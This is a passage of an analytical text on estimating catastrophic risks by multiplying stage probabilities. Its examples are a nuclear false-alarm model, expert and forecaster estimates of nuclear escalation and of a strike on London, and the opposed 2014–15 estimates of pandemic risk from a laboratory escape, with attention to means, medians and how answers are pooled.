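The 2013 model gives each of these three probabilities a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, with a mean of one half. Their product has a mean of 12.5 percent but a median of about 7 percent. The median is lower because a single low draw is enough to make the product low, while a high product requires all three draws to be high.

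For someone who accepts the model, the chance of an inadvertent war next year is the mean, 2 percent, because that chance is the average over all the values the annual risk might have. The mean is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths. The median is the value that the true annual risk is equally likely to be above or below.

Rethink Priorities (2019), a research organisation, quotes the 0.9 percent median and the interval without the mean, in a post that puts the risk of any US–Russian nuclear war at about 0.38 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues also use the median when they observe that their result is about the same as Hellman's 1 percent. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because his figure is for every route to war and theirs is for one. Taken at its mean, their model makes false alarms alone twice as dangerous as everything in his estimate. (They also compared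 the mean with 37 years free of such a war, a check that could reject only figures above about 8 percent.)

### Why the interval doesn't give the middle

Readers often have only an interval, and they commonly estimate the rest of the distribution by fitting a lognormal curve, which puts the median at the geometric mean of the two ends. For an interval of 0.02 to 7 percent, that gives about 0.4 percent, less than half the model's median.

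| | Median, model | Median, lognormal fit | Mean, model | Mean, lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible in calm and crisis | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% | 0.07% | 1% | 2% |

In the main version, the fitted mean happens to be close to the model's. In the crisis-only version, the fitted median is a quarter of the model's and the fitted mean is twice the model's. The model's results are bunched near the top but have a long tail towards zero, because a single input near zero makes the whole product tiny. A lognormal curve is symmetric on a log scale, so fitting it to results with a long lower tail lowers its median and gives it an upper tail that the model doesn't have.

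A 90 percent interval gives two points of a distribution but does not show how the probability between them is spread. Anyone using a published estimate in a further calculation also needs the mean and median, or preferably the samples themselves.

### Which inputs drive the spread

To find which uncertainties mattered most, Barrett and colleagues ranked the 10,000 draws of each input and checked how closely that order matched the order of the results. The leading inputs were:

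- the decision times for display alarms
- the number of threat conferences a year
- the share of alarms that look like land-based missiles instead of submarine ones
- the probabilities that leaders would launch

Their order of importance depends on the version of the model and on whether there is a crisis.

The terrorism inputs had little effect on the result, though they are among the least certain in the model. The rate of attacks came from a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0 to 100 percent. But in the main version, terrorism produces a median of 0.0006 attack conferences a year, compared with 0.01 from ordinary false alarms. Because the formula adds the two sources, even a large proportional error in the smaller one barely changes the total. The same proportional error in a stage that multiplies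 the main branch would change the result by almost the same proportion.

The effect of decision time is clearest in a proposal to keep missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones.

| Median annual probability | Submarines as now | One country moves them | Both countries move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible in calm and crisis | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
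| Launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The tenfold drop in the bottom row makes sense given the figures for unresolved alarms. A Russian leader has 16 minutes instead of 20 seconds, and the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline falls from about 91 percent to 1 percent.

Comparisons like this are probably more reliable than the model's absolute figures. If the true chance of a launch in a crisis is a tenth of what the authors assumed, the crisis-only risk is about ten times lower both with and without the move, but the move still reduces it by about the same factor. The authors advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and overall trends. The comparison covers only inadvertent war, and the authors warn that one country might launch a surprise attack by exploiting the other's belief that the attacker's submarines were far away.

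### Fewer alarms, but a higher chance that each one escalates

Because the real alarm rates might be lower than those of 1977 to 1983, Barrett and colleagues reran the model with rates at various fractions of that level. The estimated risk fell by less than the alarm rates did. They attribute this to the zero-failure formula. With fewer threat conferences, there are fewer cases of officers declining to promote an alarm, so the evidence that they usually decline is weaker.

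A simplified calculation for one country over 37 years, using average estimates, shows how strong the effect can be.

| Threat conferences a year | Total over 37 years | Estimated chance of promotion | Attack conferences a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| 1 | 37 | 2.6% | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 10.6% | 0.021 |

Halving the alarm count barely changes the result, and cutting the count by 90 percent lowers the result by only about a fifth. The count nearly cancels out, much as Hellman's count of provocations did. The result depends mainly on the 37 years that passed without an attack conference, which imply a rate of roughly one attack conference in 37 years or less.

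This result is reasonable if the question is whether analysts have misjudged the number of past alarms. But concluding that reducing future alarms is pointless would be a serious error. If better sensors halved threat conferences from tomorrow, the 74 past ones would still be on record, so the estimated chance of promotion would stay at 1.3 percent and the number of attack conferences would halve.

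The same arithmetic applies to a dispute that Luisa Rodriguez describes in a post for Rethink Priorities. Some people see the long list of nuclear close calls as proof that the world has been lucky, and others see it as proof that the safeguards work. Rodriguez was struck by how many of the incidents ended with staff finding no other evidence of an attack and declaring a false alarm. In the zero-failure formula, each such incident raises the rate of alarms and lowers the estimated chance that an alarm escalates, so a longer list of harmless incidents leaves the estimated overall risk about the same.

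### How the model treats dependence

The 2013 model handles dependence between events mainly by separating calm from crisis. A crisis changes which alarms count, how likely an alarm is to reach the leaders, and how likely the leaders are to launch, so the model uses separate conditional probabilities for calm and crisis.

The model treats everything else as independent. It assumes that false alarms don't affect the chance of a crisis, though a bad enough alarm might start one. It also assumes that alarms arrive at the same rate in a crisis as at other times, though forces on alert do unusual things that sensors may pick up. Finally, it assumes that terrorists don't time an attack to coincide with a crisis, an assumption the authors say may be false.

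A less obvious problem is how the formula handles time. It multiplies the yearly number of alarms by the fraction of the year that the two countries spend in crisis, which is about 0.1 percent for a 2 percent chance of a 21-day crisis. This gives the right average number of alarms during crises, but it treats each alarm as having its own separate chance of falling in one. In reality, alarms during crises would cluster, with several in the same three weeks and none in the great majority of years.

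Suppose that a crisis has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year and that every crisis brings five false alarms, each certain to cause a launch. The true risk of war is 2 percent a year, because the five launches in a crisis would be part of the same war. The formula gives 0.1 launches a year, which converts to a risk of 9.5 percent.

The published results suggest that this matters at the top of the range. In the crisis-only version, the 95th percentile is 5 percent a year for war and 4.9 percent for crises. War can't be more likely than the crisis it requires, so those top results would make sense only if nearly every crisis in those runs ended in war. Dividing the mean risk of 1 percent by the average crisis rate of 2.7 percent gives almost 0.4 launches per crisis from false alarms alone, which also looks high. The clustering problem probably explains part of that, and the flat distribution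 for launch decisions probably explains much of the rest.

The authors also assume that the uncertainties are uncorrelated, and relaxing that assumption would push the estimate in the other direction. If the probabilities of two successive stages are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, their product averages one quarter when the draws are independent but one third when the two are always equal, because high values then coincide. The promotion and launch probabilities could plausibly be correlated, since a country whose officers readily believe a warning may well have leaders who believe it too.

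*False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later paper by Barrett for the RAND Corporation, describes a cause that could raise several inputs together. By November 2015 Russia had only one working early warning satellite, so its leaders had less continual reassurance that no attack was under way. Some Russian analysts also feared that the United States could destroy their country's missiles in a first strike. Barrett argues that this fear could make Russian leaders quicker to perceive a crisis and more willing to launch on warning. If he is right, the chance of a crisis and the chance of a launch would rise and fall together, and independent draws would give too little weight to cases in which both are high.

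## Collecting stage probabilities from many experts on nuclear escalation

Hellman relied on his own judgment for the last stage of his chain, from the use of one nuclear weapon to full-scale war. An analyst with no better data can instead ask many people and combine their answers. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) did this in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In 2024 they held three workshops on US crises with Russia, China and North Korea, with a total of 36 nuclear experts and forecasters. Each workshop considered four scenarios.

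### Six thresholds and fifteen arrows

In one scenario, set in 2029, the United States and South Korea announce that they will store American nuclear warheads at a South Korean air base. North Korea fires on allied aircraft during a military drill. An allied strike on the missile battery kills 12 North Korean soldiers, and North Korean missiles then kill 13 people at the base. Participants estimated how much further the crisis would escalate from that point. Anyone who wants to repeat the exercise can find the scenarios in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* (2025).

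The escalation ladder had six thresholds, numbered from 0 to 5. Threshold 0 was the crisis, and threshold 1 lay between the crisis and a nuclear alert. The rest were a nuclear alert by the adversary (2), the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region (3), American use of a nuclear weapon (4) and a nuclear strike on a US state (5).

Participants wrote their probabilities on a printed diagram on which 15 arrows connected each threshold to every higher one. They had to give probabilities for the five arrows that led from one threshold to the next, which Kwong and colleagues call the principal pathway. They could leave the other ten blank. These were "branches" that skipped at least one threshold.

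Each number was the probability that a crisis at an arrow's starting point would move along that arrow before the crisis ended, however long that took. To get an annual risk, a reader would have to multiply the result by the number of such crises per year, which the participants did not estimate.

Nuclear use was defined to include any detonation outside a state's own territory, even a test or demonstration. This broad definition makes threshold 3 easier to reach but probably makes the next step less likely, because a blast over open sea gives the United States less reason to respond with nuclear weapons.

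### One participant's chain

If Rⱼ is the probability of reaching threshold j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of going straight from i to j, then:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ pᵢⱼ

The sum covers every threshold i below j, and R₀ is 1 because the crisis has already happened. The example below uses an invented participant who fills in two of the ten branches.

| Threshold | Arrows leading to it | Probability of reaching it |
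|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% from 0 | 40% |
| 2. Adversary's nuclear alert | 50% from 1 | 20% |
| 3. Adversary's nuclear use | 20% from 2 | 4% |
| 4. American nuclear use | 50% from 3, 5% from 2 | 3% |
| 5. Strike on a US state | 30% from 4, 10% from 3 | 1.3% |

Adding two modest branches more than doubles the 0.6 percent that the principal pathway gives alone. The participant's probability that anyone uses a nuclear weapon is 5 percent, the sum of 4 percent for the adversary going first and 1 percent for the jump from an alert to American use. Adding the figures for thresholds 3 and 4 would overstate this as 7 percent, because it would count some wars twice.

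The method depends on participants understanding conditional probability. Kwong and colleagues explained the idea and practised it with them, but some still struggled. Suppose our participant held the same views but labelled the five main arrows with the numbers from the right-hand column, giving the overall chance of each event instead of the conditional one. The product would be about 0.0001 percent, which is 10,000 times too low. An analyst looking only at the products could easily mistake this error for a strong belief that escalation is controllable.

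### What the Carnegie workshops found

Kwong and colleagues call the amount of uncertainty they found "shocking". Participants differed strongly on the overall likelihood of escalation, and the exercise did little to explain why, though it was better at showing where their reasoning diverged. Participants disagreed about which pathway was most likely and how much the type of crisis mattered, and somewhat less about whether anyone could control escalation after the first nuclear weapon was used. Kwong and colleagues also concluded from the results, very tentatively, that work on reducing risk has neglected nuclear alerts and what happens after first use.

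Participants said it was hard to predict how a crisis might escalate, yet their estimates implied that any escalation would probably climb the ladder one step at a time. Kwong and colleagues wondered whether people had skipped the branches because the diagram was so complicated. Among participants who filled in at least one branch, they found no correlation between the number filled in and the probability of escalation along the principal pathway. But that check excludes everyone who filled in none, whose answers automatically make the principal pathway the only route. These participants may have thought the branches were impossible, or they may have run out of patience.

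The workshops can't show whether a crisis with Russia is more dangerous than one with North Korea, because each had different participants and scenarios. Kwong and colleagues say they should have run the same four scenarios, with one pair of countries, at all three workshops.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) better documents the gap between experts and forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2045 at 5 percent. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave lower estimates. Experts may know more about the dangers, or people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become experts on it.

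### Twenty-four in a million for London

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety, a group that had won forecasting competitions, tried to work out whether people should leave London. Five of its members and three others estimated the risk that someone who was following the news and ready to leave would die from a nuclear explosion in London over the next month.

| Stage | Pooled value |
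|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire in the next month | 0.067% |
| A nuclear weapon hits central London | 18% |
| The person has not managed to leave | 25% |
| The person dies | 78% |
| Product | 0.0024% |

The product is 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. Someone with 50 years left to live would lose about ten hours in expectation. The forecasters judged that the lost work and hassle of leaving would outweigh this, so they did not recommend leaving.

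To pool the answers at each stage, they dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. They converted each probability to odds (20 percent is 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplied the odds together, took the nth root for n remaining answers, and converted the result back to a probability. At small probabilities, this is almost the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves.

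Dropping the extreme answers raised the group's estimate from 3.1 micromorts (range 0.0001 to 112.5) to 24 micromorts (range 7 to 61). The full range is about 0.00000001 to 0.01 percent, while Kwong and colleagues put it at 0.000000005 to 0.02 percent. By either account, the highest answer was more than a million times the lowest. A geometric mean is very sensitive to values near zero. In a group of eight, changing one answer from 24 micromorts to 0.0001 divides the mean by almost five.

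Trimming can also prevent the headline figure from changing when a forecaster is persuaded to revise an estimate. Nuño Sempere, one of the forecasters, put the chance of a strike on London at about 5 percent, the lowest in the group, partly because he thought defences might intercept the missile. After a reader pointed out that London has no such defences, Sempere said he might raise his estimate to 8 or 10 percent. The headline figure stayed at 24 because the pooling had already discarded his answer.

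The estimate for the first stage relied partly on the same kind of formula that Barrett and colleagues used for launches that never happened. Sempere counted 69 years since 1953 without a Russian nuclear attack, for which the formula gives a probability of 1 in 71 a year. He halved that because he thinks the formula tends to overestimate, and got roughly 0.06 percent a month.

### How modest disagreements multiplied to a factor of fifteen

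Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy expert at the think tank New America, replied with his own values for the same chain. He later took part in the Carnegie workshops.

| Stage | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's value divided by Samotsvety's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| London hit | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Unable to leave | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Death | 78% | 78% | 1 |
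| Product | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Scoblic's and Samotsvety's estimates differ by less than a factor of four at every stage, but all the differences are in the same direction. The two largest arise because Scoblic doubts that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. He therefore thinks it more likely to reach London, and more likely to do so before people can leave. The uncertainties in these two stages are correlated, because if Samotsvety is wrong about control, its estimates for both are too low.

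They also disagreed about what probability to assign when nobody knows. Scoblic thought 50 percent would be reasonable for a strike on London, given how little evidence there is, and then gave a higher figure. Sempere and his colleague Misha Yagudin answered that there were at least four possible outcomes (a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or escalation to places like London), so complete ignorance implied 25 percent. Scoblic replied that splitting containment into more cases could make London's share as small as one liked. He's right, but the same objection applies to his 50 percent, which treats "London" and "not London" as the only cases.

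Scoblic split the first stage into a 5 percent chance of conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25 percent chance that such a war turns nuclear. He started with conventional war because the two sides have a history of coming close to fighting and nearly always avoiding it. Escalation from such a war to a nuclear one has no such history, and he reached his 25 percent by combining an informal poll of nuclear experts with his own view.

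The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Ukraine Post #8*, used the same stages and estimated about 0.01 percent for the month, which fell between the two earlier forecasts. He had read both first and somewhat suspected himself of looking for a reasonable-sounding middle. His reasoning was quite different from theirs, however. He thought NATO had no motive to use nuclear weapons because it would win a conventional war, so he attributed most of the risk to a deliberate choice by Vladimir Putin or a foolish Western response.

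His number therefore supports the other two less than a third independent estimate would. Kwong and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of anchoring by asking participants not to reveal their probabilities during discussion. They also recommend that leaders ask each adviser which pathway is most likely, because advisers can agree on a probability for incompatible reasons.

### Pooling before or after multiplying

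An analyst with several people's answers can pool the probabilities for each stage and then multiply the pooled values, as Samotsvety did, or multiply each person's stage probabilities together and then pool the products. The two methods can give very different results, as the answers of these three invented people show.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 50% | 5% |
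| Ben | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cleo | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The product of the median stage values is 25 percent, but the median of the three people's products is 5 percent. Two of the three think the catastrophe has a 5 percent chance, yet pooling by stage gives Cleo's answer. If Cleo had said 10 percent for both stages, pooling by stage would give an answer that was too low, 1 percent, while the median product stayed at 5 percent. The two methods agree if the three people rank in the same order, from most to least pessimistic, at every stage.

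The gap is larger in real data. Samotsvety (2022) updated its forecast that October and published all seven forecasters' answers in a consistent order, which makes it possible to multiply each forecaster's probabilities across the stages. The stages now started with Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, and each had a one-month window. The letters stand for the forecasters.

| | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | London hit | Product | London hit in October, asked directly |
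|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 15% | 40% | 1.6% | 1% |
| B | 4% | 9% | 15% | 0.054% | 0.056% |
| C | 2% | 0.13% | 99.85% | 0.0026% | 0.13% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.001% | 5% | 0.00000005% | 0.000001% |
| E | 9% | 1% | 2% | 0.0018% | 0.014% |
| F | 8% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.0048% | 0.12% |
| G | 7% | 5% | 50% | 0.18% | 0.1% |

The forecasters disagreed most about whether a nuclear conflict would spread: the highest answer was 30,000 times the lowest. For the other two stages, the ratios were 270 and about 500. Multiplying the lowest answers for all three stages together, and then the highest, would give a range of 0.000000002 to 8 percent, but no forecaster holds a view close to either end.

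From these seven rows an analyst could report any of the following as the group's estimate.

| Way of pooling | Pool each stage, then multiply | Multiply each chain, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.053% | 0.0048% |
| Geometric mean of odds, highest and lowest dropped | 0.019% | 0.012% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities, nobody dropped | 0.0040% | 0.0040% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.21% | 0.27% |

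Samotsvety published the 0.019 percent figure. With medians, the answer changes elevenfold depending on whether the forecasters' answers are combined before or after the stages are multiplied. With a plain geometric mean, the order makes no difference, because the nth root of a product is the product of the nth roots. Trimming breaks that equality by removing different people at different stages. It removed Forecaster F's answer on the conflict spreading for being too high, and the same person's answer on London for being too low.

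Forecasters C and F show what can go wrong when stages are pooled separately. Their estimates differ by a factor of 230 on whether the conflict would spread and by a factor of 500 on whether London would then be hit. Yet multiplying the two stages gives similar chances that a nuclear weapon in Ukraine leads to one on London, 0.13 percent for C and 0.06 percent for F. Most likely C assumed that only an all-out war would spread, while F counted a small strike just over the border as spread. If so, their answers to the London question are conditional on different events, and the average doesn't estimate the chance of a strike on London given either one.

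For that reason, it is usually better to multiply each expert's stage probabilities together before pooling, and to publish the individual products alongside any pooled figure. The same applies when several reviewers estimate stage probabilities for AI takeover.

The choice of average matters even more than the order. The arithmetic mean of the products is the right choice if you think one of the seven forecasters is right but have no idea which, for the same reason that the mean was the right figure to take from the 2013 false alarm model. But Forecaster A alone accounts for 87 percent of that mean. The geometric mean reduces the influence of a single very high estimate, though a single very low one can pull it down almost without limit.

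Scoblic and the forecasters also disagreed about how to pool estimates. He had started from Rethink Priorities' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance per year of a US–Russian nuclear war. That figure matches the arithmetic mean of three estimates: 0.9 percent from the median of the false alarm model, 0.24 percent from a survey of 50 security experts, and 0.01 percent from superforecasters. Sempere and Yagudin pointed out that pooling by the geometric mean of odds, which they consider best practice, gives 0.13 percent. Scoblic accepted that this would lower his estimate a little. The choice of inputs also matters, since using the false alarm model's mean of 2 percent instead of its median would have raised the arithmetic mean to 0.75 percent.

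### Disagreement or confusion?

Kwong and colleagues argue that the uncertainty in their results comes from deep disagreement among skilled people about how escalation works, and is not an artefact of forecasting. This is probably true of much of the uncertainty. But an analyst can test how much of a spread comes from disagreement and how much from confused thinking, and the October 2022 forecasts did badly on that test.

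A reader of the post compared the product of each person's stage probabilities with the same person's direct answer about London. The two needn't match exactly, because the chain allows up to three months, while the direct question covered only October but included routes that don't pass through Ukraine. For A, B and G, the direct answer was between 0.57 and 1.04 times the product. For the other four, it was 8 to 48 times the product.

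Asked directly, the group gave a pooled estimate of 0.066 percent for London being hit in October, while the chain gave 0.019 percent. Routes that don't involve nuclear use in Ukraine can't explain a gap that large, because the group's pooled estimate for them was only 0.006 percent, which brings the total to 0.025 percent. Sempere gave more weight to the chain, arguing that people have little feel for probabilities below 1 percent unless they break them down. That may be so, but then it's odd that the same person's breakdown and overall estimate disagree so much.

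The same four people also gave answers that the reader found implausible for other reasons. Forecaster E, for instance, put the chance of the conflict spreading at 1 percent within a month and 15 percent within a year, which placed almost all the danger after the first month. Yagudin defended such answers, arguing that the shock of a nuclear explosion might stop the fighting for a while.

Only A, B and G passed all the reader's checks, and they have the three highest products of the seven. The published 0.019 percent is below all of them. Consistency is no proof of accuracy, and three people are too few to settle anything, but it does suggest that the pooled figure owes a good deal to answers their authors might have changed if someone had shown them the arithmetic. Yagudin agreed that the group should have checked beforehand. (The first version also contained an ordinary mistake: Sempere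 had left the last forecaster out of at least one average, and after fixing it he remarked on how sensitive the results were to individual answers.)

Conditional forecasts allow a similar check without a full chain. Hu, Kamel and Story (2026), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, report expert forecasts of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030: 1.3 percent overall, 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region, and 1.1 percent if it doesn't. The overall figure should be an average of the other two, weighted by the chance of deployment. If q is that chance, 3.4q + 1.1(1 − q) = 1.3, which makes q about 9 percent, or from 4 to 13 percent allowing for rounding. For a reader who thinks deployment is 50 percent likely, the same conditional forecasts imply an overall risk of 2.25 percent instead of 1.3.

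### Each person's own uncertainty

A range of opinions shows how much people's best guesses differ, but not how unsure each person is. Kwong and colleagues did not ask for individual ranges, fearing that this would make a one-day exercise unmanageable, and Samotsvety said it could not collect them when its forecasters met.

Two people involved in the London forecast did give wide ranges. Clay Graubard, whom the group asked to check its work, put the chance of nuclear escalation in Ukraine at 3 percent, with a range of 1 to 8 percent, and the chance of it then reaching NATO at 55 percent, with a range of 10 to 90 percent. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 0.1 to 7.2 percent for those two stages alone.

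Eli Lifland, one of the eight forecasters, wrote a quick model with a range for every stage, though he did not endorse it as his actual estimate.

| Stage | Lifland's range |
|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange in the next month | 0.01 to 0.3% |
| London hit | 10 to 50% |
| Unable to leave | 10 to 60% |
| Death | 30 to 100% |

If these are 90 percent intervals of independent lognormal distributions, the 90 percent interval for the product is about 2 to 140 micromorts. This one forecaster's interval is much wider than the group's published range of 7 to 61 micromorts, which excludes the extremes. He later said that the top of his first range should have been 1 percent.

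This affects the central estimate as well as the width of the range. Lifland initially gave a 25 percent chance that the group's estimate was at least ten times too low, including a 5 percent chance that it was 100 times too low. Another commenter calculated the expected multiplier as 0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.75. Someone with those beliefs should therefore act on a risk of about 190 micromorts instead of the headline 24. Lifland then decided he had been too uncertain and cut the two chances to 10 and 0.5 percent, but he still thought his estimate should roughly double.

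## Two opposed calculations of a pandemic starting from a laboratory escape

In the winter of 2014–15, scientists who started from the same US laboratory accident records published estimates of one laboratory's risk of starting a pandemic that differ by a factor of about 40 million. Estimates based on accident records ought to agree better than forecasts of nuclear escalation, which rely on guesses about the later stages because no such war has happened.

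The two calculations are about experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. The US government paused new funding for this kind of work in October 2014. Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) defended the pause with a rough calculation in the journal mBio, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam does such experiments, replied in the same journal in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*.

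### From one infection to an expected death toll

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are for a laboratory at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second highest of four levels of containment.

| Stage | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year | Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years in the United States, 2004 to 2010 |
| The infection spreads around the world | 5 to 60% | Simple models of how outbreaks start |
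| Share of people infected | 24 to 38% | Past influenza pandemics |
| Share of infected people who die | 1 to 60% | A supposed weakened virus (low end) and recorded human cases of bird flu (high end) |

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the low ends of these estimates together, and did the same with the high ends. The first two rows give a 0.01 to 0.12 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, and they round the upper figure to 0.1 percent. The last two rows, multiplied by a world population of 7 billion, give the number of deaths in a pandemic. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

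The published toll of a pandemic, 2 million to 1.4 billion, contains an arithmetic slip. The inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion. The final range can't have been calculated from the 2 million, because 0.01 percent of that is 200, not the published 2,000. Without the slip or any rounding, the final range is about 1,700 to 1.9 million, close to the published one.

The top of that range is about 1,100 times the bottom. The fatality rate contributes a factor of 60, the chance of spread a factor of 12, and the share infected only 1.6. If the three ranges are 90 percent intervals of independent lognormal distributions, sampling from them would give a much narrower interval of about 5,000 to 630,000 expected deaths.

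The infection rate is fixed at 0.2 percent, though it is based on only four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. A true rate of 0.07 percent would produce four or more infections about one time in 20, and a true rate of 0.45 percent would produce four or fewer about as often. Lipsitch and Inglesby also call 0.2 percent a minimum. All four infections happened in BSL3 laboratories, but the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other biosafety levels, because the government does not publish separate figures.

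They give a second infection rate from the BSL3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where workers had three infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003. That is about 1 percent per full-time worker per year, which gives an expected 10,000 to over 10 million deaths per worker-year. The two rates agree only if people spend a combined 400 hours or so a year inside the average laboratory. At the second rate, a laboratory with three people working inside full time would have nearly a 3 percent chance of an infection each year, about 14 times the first rate.

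*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) gave the 5 to 60 percent range for worldwide spread earlier and attributes it to branching process models. In such a model, each infected person infects a random number of others, and the chain of infections can die out by chance while it is still short. If each person infects 1.5 others on average, the chain takes off 58 percent of the time when those infections are spread fairly evenly (a Poisson distribution), but 33 percent of the time when they are more concentrated in a few people (a geometric distribution). A lower average reduces both figures.

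*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) used a far more detailed simulation, with individual households, schools and workplaces around a laboratory in Rotterdam. Without countermeasures, one infected worker started an outbreak in about 25 percent of runs at the lowest transmissibility tested and in more than 80 percent at high transmissibility. Transmissibility also affects how many people a pandemic infects, so the uncertainties in these two stages are correlated.

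When Lipsitch presented the calculation at a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier said he preferred no numbers to "ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell reports the remark in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* and thinks Fouchier had a fair point about expected deaths. A 0.1 percent chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9 percent chance of one death have the same expected toll, but few people would treat them alike. The 1.4 million figure likewise averages a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1.4 billion deaths with a 999 in 1,000 chance of none.

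### Six factors that multiply to nearly three million

Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed reasons why their figures might be too high, including extra containment and vaccinated staff, but had not adjusted for any of them. Fouchier made such adjustments for his own laboratory. He kept their estimate of a 5 to 60 percent chance of spread and used the same US infection records, but counted only viral infections. None had been reported, so he put their rate below 1 in 70,000 per person per year and then applied six reductions.

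| Reason for the reduction | Divide by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | About 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure prevent infection | 5 | About 80% efficacy in studies of early treatment |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | Assumed, with studies cited in support |
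| Quarantine reduces contacts | 100 | About 100 contacts in five days, cut to one or none |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Judgment, from comparisons in ferrets |

The first three reduce the infection rate to below 1 in 10 million per person per year. Ten people have access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expects less than one infection in a million years. The other three reduce the chance of onward transmission from 5–60 percent to 0.00025–0.003 percent. Multiplying the two stages gives one escape with onward transmission every 33 billion to 400 billion years. Fouchier calls this negligible and points out that the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

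He describes the estimate as conservative, which is defensible for vaccination because the 65 percent comes from the general population, while his staff have very high antibody levels and receive boosters when these drop. For containment, he acknowledges that nobody knows the size of the effect and that he assumes a factor of at least 10.

His own numbers are all fixed values, so the top of his range is 12 times the bottom only because he adopted the 5 to 60 percent range from the people he was answering. A reader who saw only the widths of the two probability ranges would think both sides were equally sure, and would not know that their estimates differ by a factor of millions.

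### Where the gap comes from

Comparing the chains requires a common unit, so this table converts Fouchier's rate per person into a rate for a laboratory of ten.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year, from the US records | 0.2% | 0.014% | 14 |
| Containment, vaccination and drugs prevent infection | No adjustment | Divide by 140 | 140 |
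| An infection spreads widely | 5 to 60% | 5 to 60% | 1 |
| Less virus given off, and quarantine | No adjustment | Divide by 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Virus less suited to people | No adjustment | Divide by 2 | 2 |
| Chance per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million |

Fouchier considers the other side's figures for people infected and killed unrealistic but gives none of his own. Even with those figures, his probabilities imply at most 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

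The infection records account for a factor of 14. Leaving out bacterial infections contributes a factor of 4, and counting people instead of laboratories contributes a further factor of 3.4, because the average US laboratory had 34 people with access and Fouchier's has ten. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* objects that people with access differ greatly in how long they spend inside. Ten people who work in a laboratory every day may run more risk than 34 who visit occasionally.

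They also object to how he estimated the infection rate from a record of zero viral infections. He used one infection in 2,044 laboratory-years as the upper limit, but laboratories with that rate would have no infections over the same period 37 percent of the time. The standard 95 percent upper limit is three divided by the number of laboratory-years, or 0.15 percent, which is only slightly below the 0.2 percent he wanted to replace. Even 0.15 percent is too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories that work only on bacteria.

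This objection is sound, but Lipsitch and Inglesby go a little far in saying that they know of no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents. The records contain 11 infections across all biosafety levels, none of them viral. Nobody has published what share of the work was on viruses. If work on viruses was as risky as the rest, the chance that none of the 11 infections would be viral is about 1 percent if viruses made up a third of the work, and 9 percent if they made up a fifth.

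Whoever is right about the records, the six reduction factors account for nearly 3 million of the 40 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby call the factors of 10 for containment and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They argue that the vaccination and drug factors partly count the same protection twice, because many workers in the US records were already vaccinated or promptly treated, so the recorded infections are largely those that these measures failed to prevent. They also estimate that vaccines and drugs together would reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100, and only if staff detect the infection early and both treatments work on the new strain.

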